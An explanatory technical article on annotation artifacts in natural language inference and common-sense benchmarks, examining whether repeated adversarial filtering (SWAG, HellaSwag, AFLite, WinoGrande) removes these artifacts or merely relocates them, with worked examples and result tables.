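# Does Repeated Adversarial Filtering Remove Dataset Artifacts or Move Them?

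## What dataset artifacts are and what it would mean to remove them

A dataset artifact is a pattern in a dataset that predicts the right answer without the skill the dataset is meant to teach or test. The best-known cases come from natural language inference, a task in which a person or a model reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide this, yet in the most widely used datasets, very simple programs that see only the hypothesis label more than half of the examples correctly.

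Dataset builders have tried to remove artifacts through adversarial filtering, which uses a model to find them. They remove or replace examples that the model gets right too easily, or collect new examples that it gets wrong, and then repeat the process on the changed data. They hope that enough repetitions will eliminate the artifacts, but each repetition may only move them elsewhere.

### How artifacts get into a dataset

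*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus SNLI, which has 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read a photo's caption without seeing the photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and each new caption became a hypothesis. The kind of caption the worker had to write determined the label, which is the answer the dataset records as correct: entailment, neutral or contradiction.

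In one premise, a woman selling bamboo sticks is talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" as the false caption. In the caption that might be true, she is selling the sticks to provide for her family, and in the true one, there are at least three people on the dock. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to show three habits of the workers: they negate something for a contradiction, add a purpose for a neutral sentence, and make numbers or genders less specific for an entailment.

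These sentences become a problem only when thousands of people use the same devices to write them. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) counts 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in SNLI's training data, all labeled contradiction. "Sleeping" also signals contradiction, since a sleeping person is not doing whatever the photo shows. The instructions may have made this worse. Their worked example turned two dogs running through a field into animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment.

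To test how much such habits reveal about the labels, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier (a program that learns from labeled examples how to label new ones) on the hypotheses alone. It used little more than which words and adjacent word pairs appeared. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI (usually MNLI), a successor to SNLI that adds fiction, letters and telephone speech, it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a neural version of the experiment on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their model scored 69.0% on SNLI and clearly beat always choosing the most common label on six of the ten. Grammar could also give away the label. In one dataset, built by swapping single words for supposed paraphrases, bad swaps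 had left broken grammar, and the model seems to have learned that a clumsy sentence is probably not entailed.

Much better models have not made the problem go away. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the test sentences and measured how much of a model's performance survived:

R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is accuracy on the intact sentences, s_pert is accuracy after the deletion and c is the accuracy of guessing. Eight large language models kept between 36% and 70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, although people find many of the altered sentences hard or impossible to label. To test whether the models had memorized MNLI, the researchers built 368 new items that no model could have seen, some in MNLI's style and some without its usual cues. All eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style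 items (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When the deletion left only nouns and verbs, removing words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items instead. These results are good evidence that the models relied on artifacts rather than memory, though most of the new items had only one human check. The same models scored 93–98% on intact cue-free items, so they can draw the inferences without the cues, but a high MNLI score does not show whether a model drew them or relied on artifacts.

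Replacing crowdworkers with language models doesn't help either. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's instructions to three language models. Classifiers trained only on the resulting hypotheses scored 86–96%, compared with 72% for classifiers trained on the human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

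### Partial-input baselines and shortcuts

The hypothesis-only classifier is one case of a partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of each example. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes building one by cutting all training and test examples down to a chosen part of the input, training a new model from scratch on the reduced training examples, and scoring it on the reduced test examples. The test examples must be held out from training, because otherwise the model could score well by remembering individual answers. The score then needs to be compared with the accuracy expected from guessing: a third for three equally common labels, or a tenth for ten answer options. If one label is much more common than the others, the accuracy from always giving that label is a fairer comparison.

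When a model sees only part of the input, a score above chance normally reveals an artifact, but it can also come from background knowledge. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions, and language models still kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better than always guessing the most common answer on the three latest test sets, so the language models were most likely relying on biology they already knew.

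An artifact is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut when a model learns to rely on it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. A model can train on data full of artifacts and still use the rest of the input. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set by whether their hypothesis-only classifier got each example right. The best full model they tried scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. They reasonably attribute the gap to heavy reliance on artifacts, but 72.7% is also well above chance. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) gives further evidence that models use the rest of the input. The full-input models it tested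 largely succeeded on examples edited so that a partial-input model must fail.

Reliance on artifacts shows up more plainly on an out-of-distribution test set, which is built independently of the training data and so is unlikely to share its artifacts. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced one for natural language inference called HANS, which contains many examples on which common rules of thumb fail. One such rule is that a premise entails any hypothesis made out of its own words, which would mean that "the dog chased the cat" entails "the cat chased the dog". Models trained on MNLI did very poorly on HANS, including BERT, which was then among the best available.

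A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect word overlap, because overlap is a relation between the two sentences. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. Feng and colleagues built an extreme case of a pattern that such classifiers miss, a toy dataset of code words in which each premise is A, C or E and each hypothesis is B, D or F. A with B means entailment, A with D means neutral, and A with F means contradiction. The remaining six pairs follow the same scheme, so every code word occurs equally often with every label. A model that reads only the premise or only the hypothesis can therefore only guess, while a model that reads both can label every pair correctly without learning anything about inference.

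Real data has milder versions. When Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples it had failed before. To see why, they compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent texts, with similar numbers for texts it treats as similar. When they added "camera" to the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the nearest training examples described a child smiling at a camera and were labeled contradiction.

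### Three ways of changing the data

Builders of multiple-choice datasets can keep a question and its right answer but replace the wrong options that a model rejects too easily. They can also delete whole examples. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) analyzes AFLite, an algorithm that deletes the examples simple classifiers predict most reliably. Builders can also add examples. People write new ones that fool the current model, researchers retrain the model on them, and the writers then try to fool the updated model. The adversary model is the one whose successes and failures guide these changes, and a round is one pass of finding examples, changing the data and refitting the model.

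Gururangan and colleagues saw early why deleting examples might not remove artifacts. If every contradiction containing the word "no" is deleted, the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it still helps predict the label. Deletion can also remove examples that are easy for good reasons. A dog is an animal, for instance, and a model should learn that. They suggested balancing such words across the labels instead of eliminating them. How far to balance them is contested, and Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view in *Competency Problems*, that no single word should carry any information about the label.

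### Telling removal from displacement

"Clean" is too vague a word to settle whether filtering works. Four measurements make the matter more definite.

**Does a partial-input baseline fall to chance?** This test requires a baseline trained on the dataset. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% of random guessing, and concludes that it is robust against simple artifacts. But these scores appear to come from prompting two general-purpose language models, without training them on the dataset's patterns. They are also F1 scores, which combine missed and false uses of each label and can fall below 33.3% even when accuracy does not. With three equally common labels, a model that always gives the same answer is right on a third of the examples, but its average F1 is only about 17%. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple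 Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how much training matters. On MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with ten options per question, a small language model given only the options scored 23% when prompted and 41% after training.

Filtering a dataset against one model guarantees little about whether a stronger or different model can still exploit its artifacts. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Without the question, prompted models found GoldenSwag's answers harder to guess than HellaSwag's. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier on the answer options alone, it scored 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag, so by that measure the cleaned-up subset was easier to guess.

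**Does accuracy rise on independently built tests?** A model's accuracy on the filtered dataset itself nearly always drops, but this proves little because the filter selects hard examples. A better test is whether training on the filtered data improves accuracy on a separate dataset like HANS. The fair comparison is with a model trained on equally many unfiltered examples, because filtering also shrinks the training set. The other two measurements would miss the problem with the code-word dataset, where every one-sided model stays at chance, however strong, but training on the data would not help on HANS.

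**Do people still agree on the labels?** A model can fail an example because the label is wrong or the question has no clear answer, so a filter that keeps failures may concentrate such examples. SNLI had many doubtful examples before any filtering. Bowman and colleagues had about a tenth of its pairs relabeled, so that each had five votes, and took any label with at least three votes as the gold label. About 98% of these pairs got a gold label, but only 58.3% were unanimous. Individual votes matched the gold label 89% of the time.

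In the table, convergence means that later rounds leave fewer usable artifacts even for new and stronger models. Relocation means that the measured artifact shrinks while another pattern, group of examples or source of error takes its place.

| Measurement | Convergence | Relocation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained partial-input baseline | Falls toward chance over the rounds | Falls for one part of the input while another part, or a combination of parts, starts to predict the label |
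| Same baseline with a new or stronger model | Falls as well | Stays well above chance, or rises |
| Independently built tests | Accuracy rises across several of them | Accuracy stays flat, or rises on one test and drops on another |
| Human agreement on labels | Holds steady | Drops, so that errors and ambiguity now explain the models' failures |

Showing convergence takes more evidence than showing relocation. One new model that learns a new pattern after a single round of filtering is enough to show relocation. Convergence is a trend, so showing it takes measurements from several rounds, and results from a model developed after the filtering can still overturn that conclusion.

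## Replacing wrong answers until a model is fooled: SWAG and HellaSwag

The original form of adversarial filtering replaces the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used it to build a test of common sense with about 113,000 questions. Each question describes the start of a scene from a video and offers four ways it might continue. In one question, a woman on a stage takes a seat at the piano. In the right ending she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, while in a wrong one she sits on a bench as her sister plays with a doll.

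SNLI had shown that people leave artifacts when asked to write wrong answers. SWAG therefore used a language model to generate far more wrong endings than the dataset needed, and used other models to discard those that were easy to spot.

### How the loop works

The raw material was pairs of consecutive video captions. The first caption and the subject of the second became the context, and the rest of the second became the right ending. For every context, a language model wrote 1,023 different endings. It was an LSTM, a kind of neural network that was common before the transformers behind today's models. Nine of the 1,023 served as the context's current wrong endings, and each round then changed some of them:

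1. Split the contexts at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train the adversary model, here called a discriminator, on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. Run it on the test part. A wrong ending counts as easy if the discriminator scores it below the real one.
4. For each test context, swap two easy endings for unused ones that score higher than the endings they replace.
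5. Start again with a new random split, and stop when the discriminator's accuracy levels off.

The researchers also defined what the loop is trying to achieve. A dataset D of N examples is adversarial for a model f if f makes large errors on examples left out of its training:

I(D, f) = (1/N) × Σᵢ L(f₋ᵢ, (xᵢ, yᵢ))

Here f₋ᵢ is the model after training on everything except example i, and L measures its error on that example's input xᵢ and label yᵢ. The loop is designed to make I large. But the value of I depends on the model f as well as the dataset D, so a large value means only that this kind of model found no usable pattern.

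SWAG's discriminator combined four small networks. The first used only the lengths of the texts and how predictable they were to the language model. The others used the words that occurred, short runs of words, and the order of common words and parts of speech. All four were meant to detect style, which should not determine what happens next in a video. To save time, the researchers used only the first network for the first 100 rounds. The combination's accuracy was still about 60% after those rounds, and it fell to near chance only after the other three networks joined the filtering. Even during SWAG's construction, filtering against one model left patterns that others could use.

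Crowdworkers checked the results, because a machine-written ending can also fool a discriminator by being a good ending. They saw the real ending alongside five machine-written ones and rated a third of these as likely. The researchers kept the real ending as the right answer only if the worker ranked it first or second, which happened 73.7% of the time. They then dropped any machine-written ending that the worker had ranked best or called gibberish.

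### Two rounds on an invented item

Suppose the context is "A man opens the oven. He" and the real ending is "takes out a loaf of bread". For brevity, this example uses three wrong endings at a time instead of nine. The discriminator scores each ending between 0 and 1, with higher scores for endings that look more like a person's writing.

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| takes out a loaf of bread (real) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
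| puts the oven in the oven | 0.10, swapped out | |
| opens a tray tray of the door | 0.15, swapped out | |
| walks across the ceiling | 0.75, stays | 0.20, swapped out |
| pours the kitchen into a cup | 0.60, swapped in | 0.50, swapped out |
| sings to the bread and folds it | 0.80, swapped in | 0.65, stays |
| combs the heat with a fork | | 0.60, swapped in |
| butters the door before closing it | | 0.70, swapped in |

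In round 1, the discriminator has learned that the language model tends to repeat words, so it easily rejects the two endings with repetitions. The loop replaces such endings across the whole dataset, and repetition becomes a poor clue. By round 2, the retrained discriminator has learned that the language model writes "walks" too often. The loop now replaces the ending about the man on the ceiling, which had passed as human-written in round 1.

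The three endings left after round 2 are all absurd, and a person would reject them at once. A stronger model might reject them too, but its score on the finished question would be the same whether it had learned that people don't butter doors or had detected a third quirk in the language model's style.

### What BERT learned from SWAG

The best model that Zellers and colleagues tried on SWAG scored 59.2%, compared with 88% for five crowdworkers voting together. But a model that saw only the endings scored about 43%, above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The researchers acknowledged that subtle artifacts probably remained, and BERT soon scored over 86%.

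To find out how BERT solved SWAG, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (*HellaSwag*, 2019) retrained it on altered versions of the dataset. BERT scored 86.7% on the intact questions and 74.8% when it saw only the endings. Scrambling the words of each ending but keeping the context lowered its score by less than ten points. With the context removed and the words scrambled, it still scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model scored on intact questions.

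Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) independently ran the same kind of check in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*. Their BERT model scored 80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it. Both teams' models therefore kept about 80% of their above-chance accuracy without the context, which the questions were supposed to require.

These experiments show that the endings contained a strong artifact. They are weaker evidence that BERT relied on it when given the full question, because a model trained without the context can only use the endings. Other results suggest that it did. BERT needed only 64 training examples to beat the best earlier model but more than 16,000 to approach human accuracy, so it seems to have learned much of what it needed from SWAG itself. A BERT trained on SWAG also scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, the successor dataset, which has the same format and shares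 some of SWAG's video captions. That score somewhat exaggerates BERT's reliance on the artifact, because the researchers chose HellaSwag's wrong endings to fool BERT.

### Why machine-written endings give themselves away

In SWAG's test questions, a person wrote the right ending and a machine wrote the wrong ones. Most training questions are the same, but in some the right answer is a machine-written ending that a crowdworker ranked best. A model can therefore answer the test questions by working out which ending a person wrote, without considering what would happen next. The filtering loop was supposed to prevent this by keeping only machine-written endings that pass for human ones, but Trichelair and colleagues found repeated words and other signs of machine writing in the filtered data.

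Filtering can remove only the signs that its discriminator can detect. SWAG's four small networks ended up near chance, but the same endings were easy for BERT. The filtering had made the difference in style undetectable to those networks, and to models with similar abilities, without removing it.

In 2019, Zellers and colleagues tried to fix this by using BERT as the discriminator. They ran the loop on video captions, once with endings from SWAG's old language model and once with endings from the first version of GPT, OpenAI's language model. BERT's accuracy fell below 30% with GPT's endings but never got below about 75% with the old model's, however long the loop ran. The loop can only choose among the endings it is given, and apparently too few of the old ones could pass for human writing. Accuracy leveling off therefore doesn't show that the artifact is gone, since the loop may have run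 out of better endings.

### HellaSwag

HellaSwag repeated the procedure with GPT writing the wrong endings and the large version of BERT as the discriminator. Its 70,000 questions come from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. On WikiHow, filtering lowered BERT's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, since a longer text gives GPT more chances to make a detectable mistake. The researchers chose two-sentence endings because these were hard for BERT while people still found GPT's mistakes obvious.

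The video captions caused the opposite problem. After filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on them, almost exactly chance, but people scored only 60%. Many of the wrong endings that fooled BERT apparently fooled people too. After several rounds of human checking to replace the realistic wrong endings, human accuracy rose to 94%, but BERT's also rose, to above 50%. Some of the difficulty that filtering created had come from questions without a clear answer.

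On the finished dataset, BERT scored 47.3% and people scored 95.6%. Every other model did worse than BERT, including several that had played no part in the filtering. Because none of those models was stronger than BERT, their low scores are only weak evidence that the filter removed artifacts in general. Zellers and colleagues also ran a more important test, in which they filtered with the small version of BERT and tested the large version, which has three times as many parameters. On WikiHow questions without human checking, the large version scored 63%, compared with about 41% when it was also used as the filter.

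Zellers and colleagues concluded that a model stronger than the filter would gain from that advantage but would not solve the task. Extrapolating from the models of the time, they estimated that reaching human-level accuracy would take a billion hours on one graphics card, unless algorithms or hardware improved. Both improved, and the best models reached 93% within about two years. Zellers and colleagues had foreseen that future models might succeed through spurious patterns. They proposed rebuilding the dataset with those models as the new adversaries, and regarding the task as solved only when nobody could rebuild it this way any more.

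### What was left in HellaSwag

A score of 93% could mean that models had learned common sense or that they had found artifacts BERT could not detect. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) looked for such artifacts by removing the context that comes before the endings. They tested ten language models, eight with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and two with 32 billion, on the 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set. They mostly computed the probability each model gave each ending, averaged over the ending's words and word pieces, and counted the most probable ending as the model's answer. They then repeated this without the context, keeping only the first words of the answer sentence where the format included them.

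On average, 68% of the answers stayed the same. With the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum dolor" in place of the question, the small models gave the same answer as with the real question 55% to 71% of the time. Memorization could explain some of the unchanged answers, but not the many that were wrong. Without the context, all ten models correctly answered the same 18% of the questions. If they had been guessing independently, all ten would be right on about one question in a million.

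Chizhov and colleagues infer that the question plays no decisive role in about 68% of cases. That goes a little too far, because a model can use the question when it has one and still reach the same answer from the endings alone. Accuracy is easier to interpret. Qwen 2.5, one of the two larger models, got 84% right with the question and about 62% without it, so the endings alone were enough for a little over 60% of its above-chance accuracy. Qwen did not have to learn GPT's quirks from HellaSwag's training data, the way BERT had learned those of SWAG's language model. Much of what GPT wrote in 2018 is probably just unlikely English to a model from 2024.

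The researchers also had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check every question for errors:

| Problem | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| At least one wrong ending is nonsense | 84.5% |
| The context is ungrammatical | 39.7% |
| At least one wrong ending is ungrammatical | 39.4% |
| The right ending is ungrammatical | 6.1% |
| Another ending is just as good as the right one | 21.1% |
| All four endings are implausible | 4.1% |
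| The ending marked as right is not the best | 3.7% |

The bad grammar in the wrong endings is itself an artifact, since a model can rule them out without reading the question. The gap between 39.4% and 6.1% overstates the difference because each question has three wrong endings and only one right one, but a wrong ending is still probably more than twice as likely to be ungrammatical as a right one. Chizhov and colleagues also blame GPT for the ungrammatical contexts. That must be a mistake, because GPT wrote only the wrong endings. The problem appears in nearly all the contexts taken from the video captions, which already existed. All these figures come from the judgments of one model, Claude, which was given the supposedly right ending and may have been too ready to agree with it.

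Length was another clue. Llama 3.2, one of the small models, chose the correct ending 72% of the time when it was the longest and 59% of the time when a wrong ending was the longest. The gap partly reflects the scoring method, since words tend to become more predictable as a text goes on.

Chizhov and colleagues made GoldenSwag by removing HellaSwag's faulty questions, those with very uneven endings, and finally those that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the context. Only 1,525 questions remained, 98.2% of them from WikiHow. The small models scored below chance on these without the context, but the last step had removed the questions on which they did well. A classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on the endings alone did better on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. One likely reason is that the cleanup removed questions in which a machine-written ending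 was as good as the real one. Those must have been among the hardest to answer from style, and GPT had written every wrong ending that remained.

### Wrong answers from newer models

Dataset builders still have language models write wrong answers and keep the ones that fool other models. *Proof2Hybrid* (2025), a method for turning mathematical proofs into test questions, has several leading models judge each wrong option several times. It keeps options that the models reject more often than not but accept at least twice. This removes obvious errors and many options that might be true, but the selection still depends on one particular panel of models.

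Newer models write more tempting wrong options. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a test of how well models understand young children's nonverbal behavior, some questions have one wrong option from an expert and two from Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that handles images and text. If all three were equally attractive, the two from the model would draw 66.7% of the errors, but they drew 77.9%. Some may have been tempting because they were defensible answers. Options that are hard to reject can also still have a recognizable style. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) compared wrong options from several language models and found them similar to one another but mostly unlike those written by people.

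*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested both machine-written and human-written replacements on questions from Ukraine's exam for judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new wrong options for 113 questions, then answered without seeing the questions. It scored 38.1%, compared with 27.4% on the original options. The higher score is consistent with the model recognizing its own writing, but the sample is too small to be sure.

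In the other experiment, Ovcharov used the right answers to other exam questions as wrong options, so every option was real law written by people. Sonnet's score without seeing the question dropped from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Ovcharov considers the new set just as exploitable as the old one, because a test-taker could bet against the model, but avoiding Sonnet's choice and guessing among the other three options would be right only 28% of the time. The greater problem is that the replacements created a new pattern. When Ovcharov chose replacements that resembled the question, the three wrong options also resembled one another, and the right answer became the odd one out.

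## Deleting the most predictable examples: the AFLite algorithm

SWAG's filter needed machine-written endings, and those endings introduced their own artifact. AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", deletes the examples that are easiest to predict and adds none, so it also works on data written entirely by people. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to build a test of common sense. Le Bras and colleagues then worked out the theory behind it and tried it on SNLI and other established datasets.

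The algorithm is lightweight because each round trains only linear classifiers instead of retraining a large neural network. A large model turns each example into an embedding once, and the classifiers multiply each number in the embedding by a learned weight and add up the results.

### What the algorithm tries to minimize

Let Φ stand for the fixed embeddings and M for the type of classifier. For any subset S of the dataset D, pick a random test part, train a classifier on the rest of S and measure its accuracy on the test part. Le Bras and colleagues call the average accuracy over all such splits the representation bias, R(Φ, S, M). They want the subset that makes it as small as possible:

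minimize R(Φ, S, M) over all S ⊂ D with |S| ≥ n

Without the minimum size n, a handful of unpredictable examples could win.

Nobody can solve this by trying every subset. A dataset of 100 examples has about 7 × 10²⁹ subsets with 50 or more members, and SNLI has about 550,000 training examples. Even for a single subset, computing R exactly would require training a separate classifier for every possible split.

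Rearranging the sum makes R much easier to estimate. A classifier's accuracy on a test part is the average of its results on the individual examples, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all test parts have the same size, each example is equally likely to land in one, so R is also an average over examples:

R(Φ, S, M) = (1/|S|) × Σᵢ s(i)

The predictability score s(i) is the share of classifiers not trained on example i that predict its label correctly. A few dozen random splits are enough to estimate it for every example at once.

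If four examples have scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, then R is 0.65. Deleting the first example would lower R to 0.53 if the other scores stayed the same. But deleting it can change all the other scores, since it may, for example, have helped the classifiers label the second one. Finding the best subset would still require trying combinations of deletions. AFLite instead uses a greedy shortcut. It deletes the examples with the highest scores, computes new scores for the rest and repeats.

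### The loop

1. Train a large model on a small part of the data, use it to compute embeddings for the rest, and set the small part aside.
2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part of t examples and a test part. Train a linear classifier on the training part and record its predictions on the test part. Do this m times.
3. Give each example its predictability score, the share of its recorded predictions that were right.
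4. Delete the k examples with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than k have a score of at least τ.
5. Go back to step 2 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer than k examples reach τ or when the dataset has shrunk to its target size n.

| Dataset | Splits per round (m) | Training size (t) | Slice size (k) | Threshold (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 64 | 10,000 | 500 | 0.75 |
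| SNLI | 64 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet (photos) | 64 | 32,700 | 33,600 | none, stops at 640,000 examples |

The training size t stays the same, so scores don't fall merely because the dataset is shrinking. More splits and smaller slices make the procedure more careful but slower, so the choice of both depends on the computing budget. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) uses a variant that trains the classifiers on the training data but also scores the evaluation examples.

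### Why the scores need recomputing

Suppose a dataset has two labels, A and B, and a cue word appears in 200 examples, 180 labeled A and 20 labeled B. If nothing else in these examples helps the classifiers, they will label all 200 as A and get 180 right. A filter that deletes those 180 in one pass leaves only the 20 labeled B, so the word, which predicted A with 90% accuracy, now predicts B with 100% accuracy. This is an extreme form of the problem Gururangan and colleagues warned about when they considered deleting contradictions that contain "no".

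Deleting 20 examples at a time and rescoring gives a different result:

| Deleted so far | Left with label A | Left with label B | Accuracy of always answering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| 80 | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| 140 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 160 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

As long as A is clearly more common, nearly every classifier predicts A, so the A examples have scores close to 1 and the filter keeps deleting them. When the counts reach 20 each, a classifier's prediction depends on which examples happened to fall into the training part. Scores drop to around 0.5, below the threshold of 0.75, and the loop stops with the cue balanced.

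This works only if the slices are small compared with the number of examples that share the cue. With slices of 100, the second round would delete the remaining 80 A examples and reverse the cue. A third round could then delete the 20 B examples, which would remove the cue along with every example that contained it. On SNLI, one slice holds 10,000 examples, enough to include every example with a particular cue, so rescoring makes reversals less likely but doesn't rule them out.

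Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite on SNLI with a filter that deletes the same number of examples using one model and one pass. They then trained and tested RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on the remaining examples. It scored 72.1% after the single pass and 62.6% after AFLite. The comparison favors many rounds, but AFLite also averages over 64 classifiers in each round, so the difference may not come from the repeated rounds alone. The lower score could also mean that AFLite is better at selecting hard examples, rather than that it leaves fewer artifacts.

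Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, offer a cleaner comparison, although with a different filter. They used a version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods, with 790 pairs of one true and one false answer. Their classifier uses six simple features of an answer, without the question, including its length and how many negations and hedges like "probably" it contains. They measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a random true answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. On the full dataset the AUC was 0.715, mostly because true answers contain more negations.

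Their filter, Audit-Prune, ranks the pairs by how strongly they reinforce these patterns and deletes the highest-ranked first. When the researchers computed the ranking only once, AUC never fell below 0.583. When they recomputed it after every deletion, AUC fell to 0.498 with 335 pairs left. Recomputing also kept more data, with 596 pairs left when AUC fell below 0.59, compared with 471 for the fixed ranking. Like the single pass in the cue-word example, the fixed ranking probably fails because it keeps deleting pairs that follow the original pattern after that pattern has stopped being useful.

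### WinoGrande

WinoGrande imitates the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written questions about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Since the two versions share nearly all their words, most words cannot reveal the answer. Sakaguchi and colleagues had crowdworkers write 77,000 questions in this style, with a blank in place of the pronoun, and kept the 53,000 that passed a check by other workers. They used 6,000 of these to prepare RoBERTa to compute the embeddings. AFLite then cut the other 47,000 to 12,282.

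Many of the deleted questions shared a pattern of sentiment. In one, a monkey liked some balls and ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting. Its twin sentence replaces "exciting" with "dull". A model can answer both by matching the positive word with the balls he liked and the negative word with the blocks he ignored. No single word predicts the answer, so a filter that looks for words associated with one label would miss the pattern.

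To measure the effect, the researchers calculated the KL divergence between the embeddings of questions whose answer was the first option and those whose answer was the second. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. It fell from 2.53 to 0.12 with AFLite, but only to 2.42 with a filter based on word associations and to 2.51 with random deletion. AFLite used these same embeddings to filter the questions, so the result confirms that the algorithm worked as intended but doesn't show what another model could find.

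RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test questions, compared with 94.0% for people. It scored 50.0%, exactly chance, when given only the part of the sentence from just before the blank onward, so the dataset looks free of artifacts by this partial-input test.

RoBERTa reached 79.1% only when its training set also included the deleted questions, for a total of 40,938. When the researchers trained it on just the 9,248 questions that AFLite kept for training, it did no better than chance. Training on about the same number from the combined set, 10,234, gave 74.7%. RoBERTa must therefore have learned something from the deleted questions that also works on the questions AFLite kept. This could be a real skill, which would mean that AFLite removed good examples along with the artifacts. It could also be an artifact that is still present in the kept questions but too faint to learn from them alone.

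Failed training may be part of the explanation. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa on the WinoGrande examples for which its predictions had varied most during an earlier training run. When these examples amounted to less than a quarter of the full training set, RoBERTa learned nothing, but replacing a few of them with easy examples fixed the problem. The 9,248 filtered questions are also slightly less than a quarter of WinoGrande's training data.

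AFLite also undid some of the protection that the twins provided. It often deleted one twin and kept the other, so about a third of the remaining questions no longer have a twin.

### SNLI with weaker and stronger adversary models

In AFLite, the adversary model consists of the linear classifiers and the larger model that supplies their embeddings. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI separately with embeddings from ESIM (a network that predates BERT), BERT, and RoBERTa. They trained new models on each filtered version and tested them on held-out examples that had gone through the same filter. All scores are percentages.

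| Tested on each version | Full SNLI | Random subset | ESIM filter | BERT filter | RoBERTa filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 53.6 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| BERT, hypothesis only | 71.5 | 70.1 | 52.3 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Training examples | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

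When the filter used RoBERTa's own embeddings, RoBERTa went from 4.5 points above human accuracy to 15 points below it. The smaller training set explains little of this, since training on a random subset of the same size lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only about four points. Human accuracy also fell, by ten points. It was calculated from votes that SNLI's annotators had already cast, so the filter must have kept a larger share of the examples on which they disagreed.

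The deleted examples suggest that AFLite removed both examples with artifacts and examples that are easy for legitimate reasons. One deleted hypothesis adds "because their brother is playing" to a scene of young men watching tennis. Crowdworkers used invented purposes like this to write neutral sentences. But AFLite also deleted the inference from a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand to "A man smiles", which is easy because it is obviously valid.

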